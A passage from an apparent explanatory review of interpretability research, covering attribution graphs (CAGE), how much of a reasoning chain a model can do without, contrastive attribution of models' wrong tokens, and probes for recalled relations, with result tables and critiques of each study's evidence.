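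$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

$A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the routes through one intermediate step, and so on. If both numbers in every line of the cupboard example get 1/2, the scores for "14" are:

| Number in the prompt | Direct score | Score with all routes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
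| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four numbers are now included, but the 2 has four times the score of the 3 only because the model added it last. If the model had added the numbers in reverse, the 3 would have the highest score. The scores reflect the order in which the model added the numbers, even though all four matter equally for getting the total right.

A cruder method would add up the direct scores from all three lines, which gives every number 1/2. But it would also give scores to numbers from calculations that the answer didn't need, whereas CAGE follows only the routes that lead to the answer. For arithmetic problems, Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct scores for the final sentence, so their results don't show how much CAGE improves on the sum.

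The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose scores were between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. In the cupboard example, coverage of the four numbers is 0 for the direct scores and 3/4 for CAGE, where only the score for the 2 is outside that range. The table averages the published results over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

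| Method that supplies the scores | Coverage, direct scores | Coverage with CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Perturbation | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Coverage rose in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average and 134% at most. Most of the gain came from the last two methods, which replace parts of the text and measure how the output's probability changes. Even with CAGE, more than half of the relevant sentences typically had a score outside the range.

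Walker and Ewetz also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, but by a smaller margin, averaging 16% for the arithmetic problems and 11% for two other datasets. A deletion test shows whether the right sentences have high scores, but not how the model used them.

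This distinction matters in one of their examples, where a model had to list three of five facts and CAGE explained the last two it listed. The direct scores highlighted only the sources of those two, while CAGE also highlighted the source of the first. Walker and Ewetz think the model was keeping track of what it had listed to avoid repeating it. But the graph only shows that the first listed fact influenced the later ones, which could also happen if the model was copying the first fact's format. To test this, one could replace the first listed fact with a different one and see whether the model then lists the original.

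Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. It assumes that influence passes along linearly. It also discards negative scores because they made the totals unstable, so the explanation leaves out any sentence that made the answer less likely.

Token scores may not distinguish roles, such as who gives and who receives. In one story problem, Mia has 12 cups and Leo has 8. If Mia gives Leo 5, she has 7 left. If Leo gives Mia 5, she has 17. In both versions, the answer depends on the sentence about Mia's 12 cups and the sentence about the gift, so CAGE could give these sentences the same scores each time. Scoring single words might not help, since both versions contain "Mia", "gives" and "Leo". The model's line, "12 − 5 = 7" or "12 + 5 = 17", shows whether it treated the gift as a loss or a gain for Mia, but a reader can see this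 without scores.

### Which steps a model can do without

Scores between steps can also help find the important steps in a long chain of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) calls a step important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. The paper studies five open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500, and keeps only problems that a model solved with its reasoning but almost always failed without it.

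They removed any step that gave away the answer and cut the reasoning off at the earliest point where it was enough for the model to answer correctly. They then tried removing the remaining steps one at a time. They kept a removal if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text was still something the model might plausibly have written.

The order of removal affects which steps remain, so they compared three ways of choosing it. The first used gradients to measure how strongly each step influenced each later one:

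$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} p_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the later step $s_j$, and $E_{s_i}$ holds the input vectors of the earlier step $s_i$. Nikankin and colleagues worked back from the last step, kept the steps that directly or indirectly influenced it, and then tried to remove the least influential ones. In the second method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the reasoning and ranked the steps. The third method used a random order. The table shows how much of the reasoning remained, averaged over the five models.

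| Order of removal | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Random | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Gemini's ranking | 38.0% | 36.9% |

About three quarters of the steps were unnecessary, even after the cut. The gradient scores left fewer steps than a random order in nine of the ten cases, but only by two or three percentage points on average. Most of the reduction must therefore come from repeatedly removing a step and checking the answer, and the scores mainly make the search faster. Gemini did worse than chance, which suggests that the model's answer often doesn't depend on the steps that look important to a reader.

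Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish the important steps from those with too little influence to count. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for Gemini. The probes used only activations from the step itself, which the model computes before it writes any later step. When the model processed a step without the problem and the earlier steps, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, so a step's importance depends on its context.

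The probes worked about as well when a different model read the same reasoning. This suggests that importance depends partly on the argument itself, and not only on how the first model used it, so any capable model can detect that importance. The model may not use the information these probes find, a limitation they share with other probes.

It is still unclear what an important step contributes to the reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort these steps by function, but the results were inconclusive. The influence scores run from earlier steps to later ones, but they don't distinguish a step that supports a conclusion from one that corrects it. Removing steps doesn't test for this difference in function either. Suppose a model reasons that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, so Ann is the tallest. If both comparisons are reversed, so that Bob is taller than Ann and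 Carl is taller than Bob, then Carl is the tallest. Both comparisons are necessary in either version, so the same steps count as important even though the answer is different.

### Why a model chose the wrong token

Attribution can also explain mistakes, by comparing the token that the model chose with a better one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin with the first wrong token in an answer and find an alternative that would have put the model back on track. They then explain the difference between the two tokens' scores,

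$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

with a version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for transformers. Parts of the text with positive scores favour the wrong token, and those with negative scores favour the right one. If the heatmap offered no explanation, they also drew a graph with one node for each token at each layer.

They analysed failures by small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on four benchmarks. Few failures qualified. For IFEval, GAIA2 and MATH, failures were most often excluded because no suitable alternative token could be found. The last column comes from an early round of checks, in which two people examined samples of failures from three benchmarks.

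| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Qualified | Explained by a heatmap or graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 12 of 19 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | – |

Heatmaps alone were enough to explain most of the qualifying failures on IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2. A closer analysis covered 57 failures from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. The heatmap showed the problem in 34 of these cases and gave no sign of it in the remaining 23.

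These proportions are rough because people had to judge what counts as an explanation. In the early round, the two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of the others. After they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases, 24 of which had an explanation. If the MATH sample is typical, heatmaps and graphs explained about 13% of all MATH failures, since most of those failures did not qualify.

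The selection also favours mistakes that depend on a single token. Errors that build up over several steps are harder to fix by changing one token, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues leave them for future work. They switched off the models' written reasoning for every benchmark except GAIA2. The results are therefore better evidence about single wrong choices than about long chains of reasoning.

In the most common pattern, important words had too little influence. In one IFEval case, models had to write a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Its heatmap for choosing the comma rather than *and* gave no negative score to the word "commas" in the instructions, while a larger model's heatmap gave that word a negative score.

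A negative score means that the word "commas" made a comma less likely. The larger model may have understood that the instruction forbade commas, or it may have learned that people who mention commas in an instruction usually want to avoid them. An instruction to use many commas would help distinguish these explanations, because the score should become positive if the model was taking account of "not allowed" in the original instruction.

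One failure on EvalPlus involved a relation between two numbers. The model had to write a function that returns the even numbers between $a$ and $b$. One example in the prompt gave the larger number first, so the code should have started counting from the smaller of the two, but the model's code started from $a$. The heatmap showed that an earlier "(a" had too much influence. This explains where the wrong letter came from, but it doesn't show whether the model had represented that $a$ could be larger than $b$.

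In one case where the heatmap was not enough, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then answer it. After repeating the request, it produced "First", the next word in the prompt, instead of the double bracket that should have begun its answer. In the graph, the bracket's influence overtook that of "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers and became the output. The graph shows when the model's prediction shifted to the wrong word, which is consistent with the model simply continuing to copy, but it doesn't show why the model didn't detect that the request had ended.

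To test the scores, Tan, Zhang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens made the model drop the wrong token in every case. When they chose tokens by plain gradients instead, it took 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the scores found text that mattered. But a switch to any other token counted as a success, even if that token was also wrong, and they did not compare the results with masking random tokens.

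Larger models corrected most of the smaller model's failures on IFEval, and their token scores became more negative, particularly for the instructions. The drop is partly expected, because the scores approximately add up to $\Delta\ell$, which becomes negative when a model gives the right token the higher probability. Its concentration in the instructions is more informative, because the total could also have fallen through changes elsewhere in the text.

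Mathematics was the hardest to explain. In one failure, the model's value for $1.0175^{20}$ began with 1.40, but the correct value begins with 1.41. A score can show that 1.0175 and 20 influenced the choice of 0, but not how the model combined them. Their roles matter, since swapping them gives $20^{1.0175}$, which is about 21. The graph has the same limitation because each node summarizes everything the model stores for a token at one layer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons.

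### Token scores for remembered relations

Some steps depend on a fact that the model learned in training, such as who someone's child is. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied how a model's activations represent the relation when the model recalls such a fact. They had four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fill in two blank names in sentences, and tested whether a linear probe could identify the relation from the activations just before the second name.

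The probe used the separate contributions of attention heads. Each of these is a sum over earlier tokens, so the probe's decision can be split among those tokens exactly. If $x_m(j)$ is the part of activation $x_m$ that came from token $j$, then

$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\, x_m(j)$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the probe's weight for the relation it chose minus an average of its weights for the others. A sentence about a bridge that crosses a river, for example, had high scores for "crosses the river" and "Bridge".

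With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the probe was right 90% to 91% of the time. Its accuracy was about 65% when it could use only what the heads had carried over from the first name, so the rest of the text supplied much of the evidence. With 16 relations, the average F1 score was between 67% and 72%, but scores varied greatly by relation. In the largest model, the score was 99.2% for "constellation", which links a star to its constellation, and 39.8% for "part of". Relations like "part of", which can link to many different things, were generally harder to identify.

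A probe might succeed by looking for words typical of a relation, such as "bridge" for "crosses". To check this, Popovič and Färber measured how typical each word was of the chosen relation in the training examples. This measure had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the token scores, and 5% to 8% of the probe's errors closely followed the typical words. They conclude that the probe doesn't base its decisions mainly on such words.

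The evidence for this is mixed, since nearly half of the positive scores went to typical words. Five examples are also too few to reveal all of a relation's typical words. If none of the examples for "crosses" contained "spans", a probe could rely on that word and the test would not detect it.

These token scores come closer to capturing a relation than an ordinary heatmap does, because the output they explain is the name of a relation. But that output is the probe's decision, and Popovič and Färber note that explaining it is not the same as explaining the model's computation.

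The experiments also kept the roles fixed. The relation "child" leads from a parent to a child, and a sentence can mention either of them first. In the test with five relations, Popovič and Färber left out sentences that mention the child first. In the test with 16, they changed the prompt for such sentences so that the model still had to recall the child. The experiments therefore never tested whether the probe could tell if the missing person was the parent or the child. A test of roles would include pairs such as "Eve is Ruth's mother" and "Ruth is Eve's mother" and check whether the probe identifies the mother in each.
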